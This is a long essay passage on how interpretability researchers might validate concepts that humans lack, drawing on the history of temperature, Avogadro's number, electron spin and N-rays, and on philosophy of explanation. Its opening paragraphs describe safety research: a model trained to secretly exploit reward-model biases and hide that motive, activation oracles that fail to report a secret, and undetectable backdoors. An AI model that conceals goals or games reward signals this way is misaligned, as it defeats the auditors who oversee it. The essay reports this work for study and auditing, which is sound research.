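Researchers can only measure how well an AI system reads activations by testing it on concepts they already know. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that good results on some concepts may not carry over to others. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gave hints without saying it. They then trained activation oracles on different copies and asked the oracles to name the secret word from the activations.

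| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Secrets named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Copy with a different secret | 71% |
| Copy with the same secret | 35% |

An oracle did worst on the secret that was present throughout its training, although one would expect it to do best on that one. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle contained the information but didn't report it. These results are from the setting with the largest effect. The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about their secrets.

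One possible reason is that a concept present in every training example never helps the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it. Much the same could happen with a concept humans lack, which might be present in the activations throughout training but absent from every training answer. The oracles with this blind spot could often still name other secrets, so a test on familiar words could easily have missed the problem.

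An auditing game gave a more encouraging result. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on an invented study of biases in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to secretly exploit those biases. AI agents had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, agents found it 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. The autoencoder's training texts didn't include the invented study, but both of its halves started as copies of the model that had been trained on it. This supports the idea that a copy can describe what it has already learned. The motive was also one that people can state in a sentence.

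Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour, which a model might not be able to describe even though other methods can detect it. The descriptions also leave 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and an unfamiliar concept could be in that part. Each description is shorter than 500 tokens and stays close to the style of Claude's summaries, so a concept that takes forty pages to state is unlikely to appear in one.

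A verbalizer might find an odd word for such a concept, as Gemma did when it offered "lack" as a synonym for a terse style. Rewording the description would probably remove that word and make the reconstruction worse. Rewording a private code has the same effect, so researchers might reject the word as an artefact. Testing the description with an independent reconstructor would help. If that reconstructor could also use the word, the word would be more than a convention between two systems trained together.

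Natural language autoencoders also describe one activation at a time, whereas an explanation of a concept has to cover many cases. Bazzani and Mossing came closer to describing concepts by taking directions for 58 known concepts, adding each direction to activations, and checking whether the resulting descriptions mentioned the concept. With an unfamiliar concept, they would have had no word to look for. Researchers could instead compare the descriptions with and without the added direction, write down what seems to differ, and measure how well this written account predicts the concept's values on new inputs.

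## Combining independent tests, as science did for its unfamiliar concepts

A false explanation can pass any of the tests described so far. A parasite feature can pass interchange interventions, for example, and an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation from a description full of mistakes. One response is to use several tests that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. On this view, the case for a concept depends not on any single result but on how hard it would be to explain all the results together if the concept were an artefact.

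Scientists have often had to work this way, because many of their concepts were once ones that nobody had.

### Temperature before there was a standard

People have always felt heat and cold, but for most of history they had no concept of a quantity that puts 40° halfway between 30° and 50°. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on a 2004 book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, covers how scientists came to measure temperature. The slides quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water solved part of the problem, but thermometers that agreed at both points still disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°, one filled with alcohol read 44° and one filled with water read 26°.

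Chang calls the underlying difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. To work out a temperature (X) from the height of a liquid (Y), someone needs a law, X = f(Y), but to test that law, they would already have to know X. Researchers face the same problem when they check a reading of a concept they don't have.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should end up halfway between the two temperatures. On a scale where water boils at 80°, a mixture that should have been at 40° read 38.6° on a mercury thermometer, 33.7° on an alcohol one and 19.2° on a water one, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton argued that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated,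 and René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they were cooler.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that two thermometers of the same type agree in the same conditions. If they disagree, that type can't be a reliable guide to the true temperature. Chang calls this test comparability.

| Thermometers compared | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mercury in two kinds of glass | 6.5°, near 350° |
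| Air at two different densities | 0.29°, near 340° |
| Air and another gas | 2.95°, near 320° |

Regnault chose air thermometers. The test needs almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that a real quantity can't have two values in the same situation. However, it doesn't show that air expands evenly as the temperature rises, and two types of thermometer could each have passed it and still disagreed with each other. Regnault's apparatus also used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of a little air in its connecting tubes, though the resulting errors were small. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that there was no final proof, and that somebody had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

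Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast explains as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. People first trusted simple thermometers because they roughly matched what people felt. They then trusted thermometers over their hands, since lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. William Thomson later looked for an absolute temperature, which NYU describes as independent of any physical thermometer. In *Sensory Measurements*, Barwich and Chang argue that all measurement, including that of sensations, depends on this kind of gradual correction.

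A researcher can test a machine concept for comparability without understanding it, by repeating the method with different data or a different random start. The variables that a program found in videos of a double pendulum would fail this test, because the program found different variables each time it restarted.

Agreement between different types of instrument can add more support. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU, Chang considers each of these other methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and thinks their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

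### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Around 1900, chemists routinely used molecules in their calculations, but some prominent scientists doubted that molecules existed. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as about two grams of hydrogen gas. The French physicist Jean Perrin described thirteen different procedures for determining it (Coko 2019, *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*).

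Several of them used Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. The grains become rarer with height, as air does in the atmosphere. If n(h) is the number of grains at height h, then

n(h) ÷ n(0) = exp(−Nmgh ÷ RT)

where m is the mass of a grain (less the mass of the liquid it displaces), g is the strength of gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Counting grains at two heights therefore gives N. Another procedure measured how far grains of radius a drifted in a time t through a liquid of viscosity η:

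average of x² = RTt ÷ (3πηaN)

Other procedures had nothing to do with grains. Perrin's 1913 book *Les Atomes* includes these results:

| Procedure | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Heights of grains | 6.83 |
| Drift of grains | 6.88 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Heat radiation | 6.4 |
| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |

The modern value is 6.02.

*Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* calls the usual argument from such results "the blunt rationale". The argument is that thirteen independent procedures would be very unlikely to agree if there were no molecules. Suppose each could have given any of ten very different values. If nothing connected the procedures, the chance that the other twelve would match the first would be one in 10¹².

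The figure is valid only if the procedures share no errors. The three results for grains in the table are all 8% to 14% too high, and all three calculations use the grains' size. Another experiment with grains would therefore have added less than the measurement with radium did.

Philosophers still disagree about what Perrin proved. According to Mayo (1986), Nancy Cartwright thinks Perrin inferred only the most probable cause of the observations, without committing to any particular theory of what molecules are like. Van Fraassen (2008) argues in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that the standard story distorts both Perrin's work and its significance. *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024) adds that some realists assess the evidence with an objective kind of probability that van Fraassen rejects, so the two sides also disagree about how evidence works.

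Whether unobservable things exist matters less for neural networks, because researchers can read every number in them. But Cartwright's caution still applies, because several measurements may all indicate that a single thing affects a network's output without revealing much about what it is.

### Electron spin

People can at least imagine molecules as small objects, but electron spin has no everyday counterpart. By 1925, physicists could describe many of the lines in the light that atoms give off by assigning four numbers to each electron. The fourth number always had one of two values, but nobody knew what it meant. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two young physicists in Leiden, suggested that it described a rotation of the electron.

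Electron spin explained several things at once. Some spectral lines come in close pairs, which would correspond to the two ways an electron could rotate relative to its orbit. Spin also explained the complicated splitting of lines in a magnetic field, provided the electron was twice as magnetic as classical physics would predict for its rotation. It also fitted a new scheme of energy levels for hydrogen that Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit had recently worked out. The scheme allowed a line in the spectrum of ionised helium that the accepted theory had forbidden. Goudsmit recalls in *The discovery of the electron spin* that theorists had blamed the line on poor experiments.

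There were also serious objections. In *Fifty Years of Spin*, Uhlenbeck describes consulting Hendrik Lorentz, the leading Dutch physicist. Lorentz calculated that the surface of such an electron would move at about ten times the speed of light. Uhlenbeck wanted to withdraw their paper, but their supervisor, Paul Ehrenfest, had already sent it off and told them they were young enough to get away with a stupidity. (Goudsmit doesn't remember ever thinking the idea was wrong.) Then Werner Heisenberg pointed out that the formula for the pairs of lines was wrong by a factor of two.

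Niels Bohr knew about both problems and expected them to disappear. Wolfgang Pauli refused to accept spin until 1926, when Llewellyn Thomas showed that the factor of two came from an overlooked effect of relativity. In 1928, Paul Dirac's equation for the electron accounted for this factor and for the electron's extra magnetism, which Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit had assumed. Spin also implied that a hydrogen atom acts as a magnet with two possible orientations even when its electron has no orbital rotation. In 1927, Phipps and Taylor confirmed this by splitting a beam of hydrogen atoms in two.

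Lorentz's objection was a good argument against picturing the electron as a small rotating ball, and physicists eventually gave up that picture. An electron has to turn through 720° to return to its original state, whereas a ball needs only 360°. The picture helped Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit find the concept of spin, but physicists would have had to reject spin if they had insisted on the picture. They kept the concept because measurements confirmed its consequences, which didn't depend on the picture.

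### N-rays

In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, that supposedly made faint lights look brighter. Other researchers reported seeing the effect, and The Spectator (1907) reports 176 original papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906.

The evidence came from several kinds of experiment. In one, a prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and an observer in a dark room found its bright bands by moving a thin line of luminous paint. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904. APS's *September 1904* recounts that Wood secretly removed the prism and Blondlot kept reporting the same pattern.

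Kook Science's *N-ray* reproduces the letter that Wood then sent to *Nature*. In one test, an observer tried to tell from a spark's brightness when Wood's hand was blocking the rays, and never got it right. Another experiment used a steel file that supposedly gave off N-rays and made a dim clock face easier to see. The experiment worked just as well after Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood. In the photographic tests, which seemed more objective, the spark's brightness varied by about 25%, and the person who moved the plate by hand every five seconds knew which image was supposed to come out brighter.

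The experiments used different equipment, but in all of them someone who knew what to expect could influence the result, so their agreement was very weak evidence. Wood proposed a better test with two sealed screens that looked identical. One would contain wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other would contain dry paper. The photographer wouldn't know which was in place.

Wood didn't need to understand N-rays to design this test, and a similar one would work for a machine concept. A researcher could secretly replace a concept vector with a random direction and see whether the judges, human or AI, still reported the concept.

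### Defining a concept by its role

If people can't picture spin, it may seem unclear what they mean by the word. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested an answer in 1929, and David Lewis developed it in 1970. Let T(spin) stand for everything the theory claims about spin, with every other term already understood. Ramsey replaced the new term with a variable:

there is an x such that T(x)

Lewis then defined the term as whatever fits:

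spin = the one x such that T(x)

Here T includes the claims that every electron has the property, that measuring it along any line gives one of two values, and that it makes the electron magnetic. Lewis also allowed a term to name something that fits the theory only approximately, so "spin" can refer to a real property even though its discoverers were wrong about the rotation. We could name a concept humans lack in the same way, using the inputs that activate it and its effects on the model's output.

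Such definitions are weak because x could be almost anything. Replying to a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that some relation with the required structure always exists if there are enough objects. The proof that some alignment map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it raises much the same problem. Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others and make better candidates for x. For an unfamiliar concept, though, researchers would need a way to recognise natural properties without simply favouring the ones people already use.

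In a 1955 paper on construct validity, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to validate a test of something like anxiety when no accepted measure of it exists. They proposed using a network of laws that connects the supposed attribute, or construct, to observations and to other constructs. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should probably rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment, and they shouldn't depend much on vocabulary. Each confirmed prediction supports both the questionnaire and the theory.

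A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the questionnaire, the theory or the experiment. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics, and NYU presents Regnault's method as a way to reduce the problem, since it relied on so few assumptions. A concept with many connections gives researchers more predictions to test, but also more possible causes to consider when a prediction fails.

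The philosopher Ian Hacking relied less on theory. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists searching for quarks sprayed electrons and positrons onto a small metal ball to change its charge. He concluded that if people can spray something, it is real. He required that people understand a supposed entity's effects well enough to use it as a tool for studying something else, rather than only do experiments on it.

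By this standard, researchers have good reason to think a direction is real if they can use it to control a model in many different experiments. But parasite features also have reliable effects, so Hacking's argument doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction or that anyone has described it correctly.

### General intelligence

A construct can also pass many statistical tests while experts go on disagreeing about what it is. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Spearman explained this with a single general factor, g, that affects every test to some degree. If λᵢ is the strength of g's influence on test i, the correlation between two tests should be

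rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

If three tests were related only through a general factor, with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlations between them would be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Real tests of mental ability nearly always correlate positively, and a general factor typically accounts for a large part of the differences in people's scores. Scores also help predict school grades and performance at work. In 2004, Johnson and colleagues found that the general factors from three different sets of tests were almost perfectly correlated.

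But in 1916, Godfrey Thomson had shown that the same pattern can arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind has a great many small, unrelated elements, and each test uses a random selection of them. If test i uses a proportion pᵢ of the elements, the expected correlation between two tests is

rᵢⱼ = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

Tests that use 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements would therefore have exactly the same three correlations as before. Thomson's model also implies that different sets of tests will produce nearly the same general factor if each set is broad enough. The agreement Johnson and colleagues found is good evidence that the tests measure something stable, but it doesn't show whether that is one cause or an average of many.

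Perrin's results were more informative because theory gave each procedure its own formula, and all the formulas contained the same number. Correlations between mental tests don't have to meet such a strict condition. Like g, a direction that summarises many activations in a network might combine several unrelated processes. But researchers who study networks, unlike psychologists, can remove the direction and see whether its supposed effects disappear together.

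### Scoring explanations by their virtues

Scientists often compare explanations by general qualities such as simplicity and scope. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these qualities into a framework for interpretability. They cite two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but described inconsistent mechanisms. Without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

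Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to describe a causal chain between real parts of the model and to make testable predictions. They then draw a long list of virtues from four approaches in the philosophy of science. One virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

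P(x | E) is the probability of observation x if explanation E is true. The simplified version of Perrin's argument assumes ten possible values and perfectly accurate procedures. If molecules exist, each of the thirteen results has a probability of 1/10, and so does the whole set of matching results, because one result fixes the rest. The probability of the whole set divided by the product of the individual probabilities is therefore 10¹². If the thirteen procedures were unconnected, this ratio would be 1.

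They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations. The first is simplicity. The second is fruitfulness, or success with observations that weren't available when someone devised the explanation. The third comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

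so that any small change makes the explanation fit worse or become more complicated by more than it gains. A complete record of a network's calculations is perfectly accurate but has none of these three virtues.

N-rays show why the third one matters. When Wood couldn't see the spark brighten, the observers said his eyes weren't sensitive enough. When they couldn't tell which way round the prism was, they blamed fatigue. Explanations like these could reconcile the theory with almost any result. The theory of spin was much harder to adjust, so a factor-of-two discrepancy was a serious problem for it.

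Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, causal accounts of circuits, and compact proofs. All four produce explanations that tests could refute, but none unifies different observations well, and only compact proofs make even moderate use of general laws. They warn that explanations from sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because features that hardly affect the model's output are effectively free parameters.

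The framework helps identify what a method neglects. It is less helpful for deciding about a single unfamiliar concept, because its ratings are judgements about whole methods and it has no formula for weighing one virtue against another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. They also regard the virtues as signs of truth, which some philosophers dispute. Van Fraassen, for example, treated simplicity in a 1980 book as a reason to use a theory, not a reason to believe it.

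### Shared assumptions and human judges

The main danger in combining tests is that they may share an assumption without anyone noticing. For example, in the study that taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters, the choice of puzzles and the test for novelty relied on the same concept vector. If AlphaZero doesn't store a concept as a direction, both steps could go wrong.

Counting how many tests a concept has passed therefore makes little sense. Researchers should list the assumptions behind each test and look for another test that doesn't depend on them. They may still miss an assumption that nobody has thought to question, as De Luc's critics showed with the heating of water.

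A deeper objection is that human observers took part in all these historical cases. They felt the heat, counted the grains and decided which results to believe. They also eventually learned the concepts, and physicists now teach spin to undergraduates. Any patterns in nature that no scientist could learn would be unlikely to appear in a history of successful concepts. The history is therefore good evidence that independent tests can validate a concept before people are comfortable with it, but it contains no clear example of a concept that no one ever came to understand.

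People played very different roles in these cases, however. Blondlot's experiments failed because they used human observers as the detectors. Regnault needed people only to read numbers off a scale, which a machine could do. It is harder to replace people in deciding how much a disagreement matters. Bohr and Pauli both knew the formula was wrong by a factor of two, but Bohr thought a better calculation would fix it, while Pauli thought spin was a mistake. Bohr was right, but someone with the same confidence in N-rays would have been wrong. Researchers who combine tests of a machine concept can at least decide, before they see the results, which failures would make them give it up.

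## Does an explanation have to be graspable by some human?

Scientists eventually learned to work with temperature, molecules and electron spin, so those cases can't show whether an account that no person could ever grasp would still explain a concept. Suppose a million-line program calculates exactly when the pattern behind move 37 is present. It passes every intervention and prediction test, but nobody can understand it. Some philosophers would say that researchers have an explanation they can't use, while others would say that they haven't explained anything yet.

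That disagreement is about what an explanation is. Whether any concept really is beyond human reach is a separate, factual question.

### Facts about causes, or something people can use

The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the subject in the mid-twentieth century, thought of a scientific explanation as an argument from premises that include general laws to a statement of what happened. He set aside the argument's effect on a listener as a matter of pragmatics. A mathematical proof is valid even if a particular student can't follow it, and Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that was equally independent of the audience.

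Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes several things people mean by "explain". A teacher may explain the nerve impulse, and so may a mathematical model or the teacher's mental picture of it. But people also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across a neuron's membrane explains the impulse, and this could be true even if nobody had ever known it. Craver thinks a philosophical theory of explanation should rest on this last sense, which philosophers call ontic because it concerns what exists. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1989 that such explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

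Hempel's account partly depended on people. For statistical explanations, he made the relevant probabilities depend on what scientists already know. Alberto Coffa objected in 1974 that no coherent theory of explanation could include this dependence.

Craver's best argument is that students' understanding of an explanation makes no difference to whether it is correct. A teacher, Jon, might say that black holes inside the cell produce nerve impulses, and the students might understand this perfectly and repeat it in the exam. Or Jon might give a flawless lecture that leaves everyone confused. In both cases, whether Jon's account is correct depends on what happens in neurons.

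*Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) objects to the ontic view on the grounds that people judge explanations as good or bad by various norms, but ions don't aim to meet any. Bokulich's *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) likewise treats explaining as something people do with representations. On this view, they directly explain a particular representation of a phenomenon, chosen for a particular research project.

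For validation, much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Researchers validate a text, a formula or a program, not the facts it describes, such as a flow of ions. Whether it is correct depends on those facts. Craver agrees that representations convey explanatory information, provided they describe the right facts. The two sides still disagree about whether a correct text that nobody can use should be called an explanation.

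The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. By "intelligible" he means that they can use the theory, and his test is whether they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who could only feed numbers into a formula would fail this test.

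De Regt's standard depends on scientists' skills, which change. Christiaan Huygens found it absurd that gravity could act across empty space, but later physicists were used to the idea. An explanation that is unintelligible now may therefore become intelligible. De Regt had human scientists in mind, but his standard doesn't require the user of a theory to be human.

Not every account that connects explanation with understanding requires that someone be able to grasp the explanation. Michael Strevens holds that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. On this view, understanding depends on explanation, but an explanation could still be correct without anyone grasping it.

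Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine parts of both views. They think that a network which has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", made up of its internal representations and what it computes with them. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so predicting the right outputs isn't enough. But they also say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals. They point out that a zip file may be shorter than the original without being easier to understand.

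These claims are compatible because many descriptions of different length and detail can be true of the same network. Faithfulness depends on how well a description matches the network, and intelligibility depends on whether a reader can understand it, so the million-line program could be faithful but unintelligible.

### A mind that need not be human

A position between these two is that some possible mind must be able to grasp an explanation, but that mind needn't be human.

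Philosophers of science have nearly always treated science as something that people do, with results that people know. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives a reason to take other minds seriously by arguing that computers are now better authorities than people in a growing number of fields. This creates what he calls the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their abilities. He distinguishes fully automated science, in which human limits would no longer matter, from a hybrid situation, in which machines do part of the work and people still use the results. Scientists in the hybrid situation have to design their representations to suit both computers and people.

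Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They have a point about the basic question, since scientists have long relied on instruments and on colleagues whose work they couldn't check. But at least one person usually understands a colleague's work, while there may be nobody who understands a machine's concept.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, discusses a similar middle position about languages, which he calls the cognition-first line. On this view, something is a system of representation only if some possible thinker could use it as one. Eklund isn't sure how attractive the idea is. He gives the example of a language with infinitely many sentences, each of which has no parts and stands for a different set of ways the world could be. No person could speak it, though a more powerful creature might. Someone who takes the cognition-first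 line could still ask what would make one of these sentences stand for one set rather than another.

Requiring that some possible mind could grasp an explanation excludes very little. A mind with enough memory could take in the complete list of a network's calculations and might understand them easily. The requirement is useful only if it specifies a mind that researchers can test. For example, they could give an AI system only the explanation and test whether it can predict how the network would respond to changes, without running the network. This resembles de Regt's test, with an AI system in place of the scientists.

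### Following the steps and grasping the whole

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. The network has ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections between them. The bank lets Lucie watch every calculation that produces the score, but she still doesn't know what counted against her. Cappelen and Dever doubt that she would know even if she could hold all the numbers in her head at once.

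If each connection took ten seconds to work out by hand, Lucie could finish them all in about ten weeks of full-time work. She could then follow the calculation, but she wouldn't necessarily grasp it. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a larger example. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 23 years to read its 17 million lines, though a team could do it much faster. The readers might confirm every step and still lack the understanding that Thurston wanted from mathematics.

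People can also grasp things that they can't follow step by step. Everyone who can count understands what it means for a list of a billion digits to contain an even number of ones, although checking one digit a second would take more than thirty years. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce. Physicists came to understand both by finding the right concepts for large numbers of molecules.

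Humphreys's best-known idea is epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and too complex. Even if the steps are opaque in this way, the result may still have an explanation people can grasp. Humphreys says that if mathematicians found an exact formula for a problem that now needs a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. In that case, the obstacle would have been a gap in mathematics rather than human nature.

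Memory is a harder limit to overcome than time. Paper lets people store more, but it doesn't let them consider more things at once. They usually get around this by dividing a problem into parts, naming each part and thinking with the names. This works if each part makes some sense separately. If a concept depended on ten thousand quantities that all affected one another, and no group of them meant anything without the rest, more time and paper might not help. The limit on how much people can consider at once would then also limit the kinds of things they can think about.

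### Arguments that people can understand everything

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state two versions of explanatory optimism, their conjecture that few or no important machine concepts are alien (impossible to translate into human terms):

- **Strong explanatory optimism:** people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class".
- **Weak explanatory optimism:** people can understand most of its important behaviour.

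Both versions allow people plenty of time, good and concise explanations, and tools such as memory devices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either version. They ask other researchers to state both versions precisely and then prove or refute them.

The strong version can't yet be refuted, because nobody has defined the complexity class. If people failed to understand some model, a defender could say the model belonged to a higher class. The weak version depends on how researchers measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained, but a hidden behaviour triggered by one input in a million would account for almost none of the variance. People could understand 99% of a model's behaviour by this measure and still miss the part a safety auditor most needs to know about.

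Both versions also need a rule about tools. If a copy of the network counts as a cognitive tool, anyone can apply any of its concepts to new cases by running it, so no concept would be alien. A reasonable rule might allow a calculator that carries out steps the person has chosen, but not a device that simply gives the answer.

David Deutsch, the physicist whose work inspired the principle, argues that any creature able to create explanations by guessing and criticising its guesses can in principle explain anything that can be explained. A more intelligent creature might have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own with computers. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reading notes on his 2011 book, quotes the view he opposes, which is that there is no reason to expect human brains to understand neutrinos or quasars, because human senses can't detect them. But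 people built instruments that detect both and developed theories that explain both. Deutsch considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that other minds could understand things that ours never could.

This argument is modeled on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and so can a patient person with pencil and paper. But this shows only that people can carry out any computation, which they can do without understanding it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Lucie is in a similar position when she watches the numbers go by. Deutsch's argument also requires a second kind of universality, that people can understand any explanation, and nobody has proved that they can.

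The history of science gives his argument some support. People have learned to reason about curved space and electron spin, which nobody can picture, by dividing these unfamiliar ideas into manageable steps. The argument would extend to machine concepts if they can be divided in the same way, but training rewards a network for good outputs, not for concepts that split into manageable parts. So a general argument about human minds can't establish whether people can understand a network's concepts, because that depends partly on how networks happen to be organised.

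### Arguments that some things are closed to us

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure. A property is closed to a type of mind if that mind can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Electrons are closed to dogs, for example, though electrons aren't mysterious. McGinn suggested that whatever property of the brain produces consciousness is closed to people in the same way. People know their experiences through introspection, which doesn't show them their neurons, and they can't see experiences by observing a brain. He thought that theories built on observations of the brain would only add more physical concepts, and so would never reach the property that connects neurons to experiences.

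McGinn's idea answers Deutsch's charge about the supernatural, because a property can be part of nature, and another kind of mind could understand it, even if no human can. But McGinn's argument about consciousness doesn't apply to neural networks. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, and they don't have to connect the network with private experiences they can't observe. Showing that any machine concept is closed to humans would require a different argument, probably one based on the concept's size or structure.

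The comparison with dogs is also weaker than it looks. A dog can't wonder what electrons are, whereas people can ask what the inputs that activate an unfamiliar feature have in common, design experiments to find out, and write down what they learn for others. They may still not understand the answer, but they have ways to make progress that a dog doesn't.

A limit of kind might also affect one way of having a concept and not another. A person born blind can learn the physics of red light and sort red objects with an instrument that measures wavelength, but can't recognise red by looking. For most scientific purposes, the physics is enough. Similarly, people might learn to reason correctly about a machine concept but never be able to spot it in a chess position.

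### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the idea of concepts totally different from our own by asking what could count as evidence of them. He identifies a conceptual scheme (a whole system of concepts) with a language, or with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A totally different scheme would then be a language that is largely true but impossible for us to translate. Davidson argues that we have no grasp of what "true" means for such a language.

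He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for theories of truth. For every sentence of a language, the theory should imply a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side names a German sentence, and the right side translates it into English. Without a translation, we couldn't fill in the right side. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to languages, independently of translation.

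One reply is that translation might fail gradually. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but Plutonian would be too different from English for us to translate. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian rather than doing something else. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

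Davidson's conclusion is about what anyone could be in a position to judge. He doesn't infer that all speakers share one scheme. He says that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. His argument therefore supports explanatory optimists less than it may seem to.

Davidson also allows for small failures of translation. One language may have a predicate with no match in another, as long as the two share enough for someone to identify the gap. Move 37 fits this description. People and AlphaGo share the board, stones, rules and aim of winning, and the unfamiliar pattern is one way of sorting positions within that game. An alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense could be a single gap of this kind, so Davidson's argument doesn't rule it out. Eklund wouldn't call such a concept alien, because he reserves the word for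 languages with a different structure, such as one whose sentences contain nothing like nouns or predicates. But he accepts that people might be unable in practice to learn some ordinary predicates.

The argument is stronger against larger claims. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses it against Beatrice Fazi's proposal that language models create self-enclosed worlds, detached from human experience.

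Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think AI systems could have contents that no human language can express, and they give two replies to Davidson. First, we might recognise that a system is sorting objects intelligently even though none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have. The first reply describes a local gap between the system's categories and ours, which Davidson already allowed. The second shows that his method may not apply to AI systems, but he could answer that we then have less reason to think they express anything.

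Their more radical example is an AI system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods. It adopts strange projections, mixes spatial with political relations, and eventually produces maps that no person can read. Davidson would ask why anyone should still call them maps. A good answer would be that another system, given only the map, reaches places it otherwise couldn't find. People can use that evidence without translating the map's symbols, but they still have to recognise what the map is for. This requires some common ground, though much less than a translation would.

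Researchers can test whether a neural network uses a concept without deciding whether the network has a language or beliefs. Such tests can show that there is something to understand before anyone has translated it, but they can't show that the concept is beyond human understanding.

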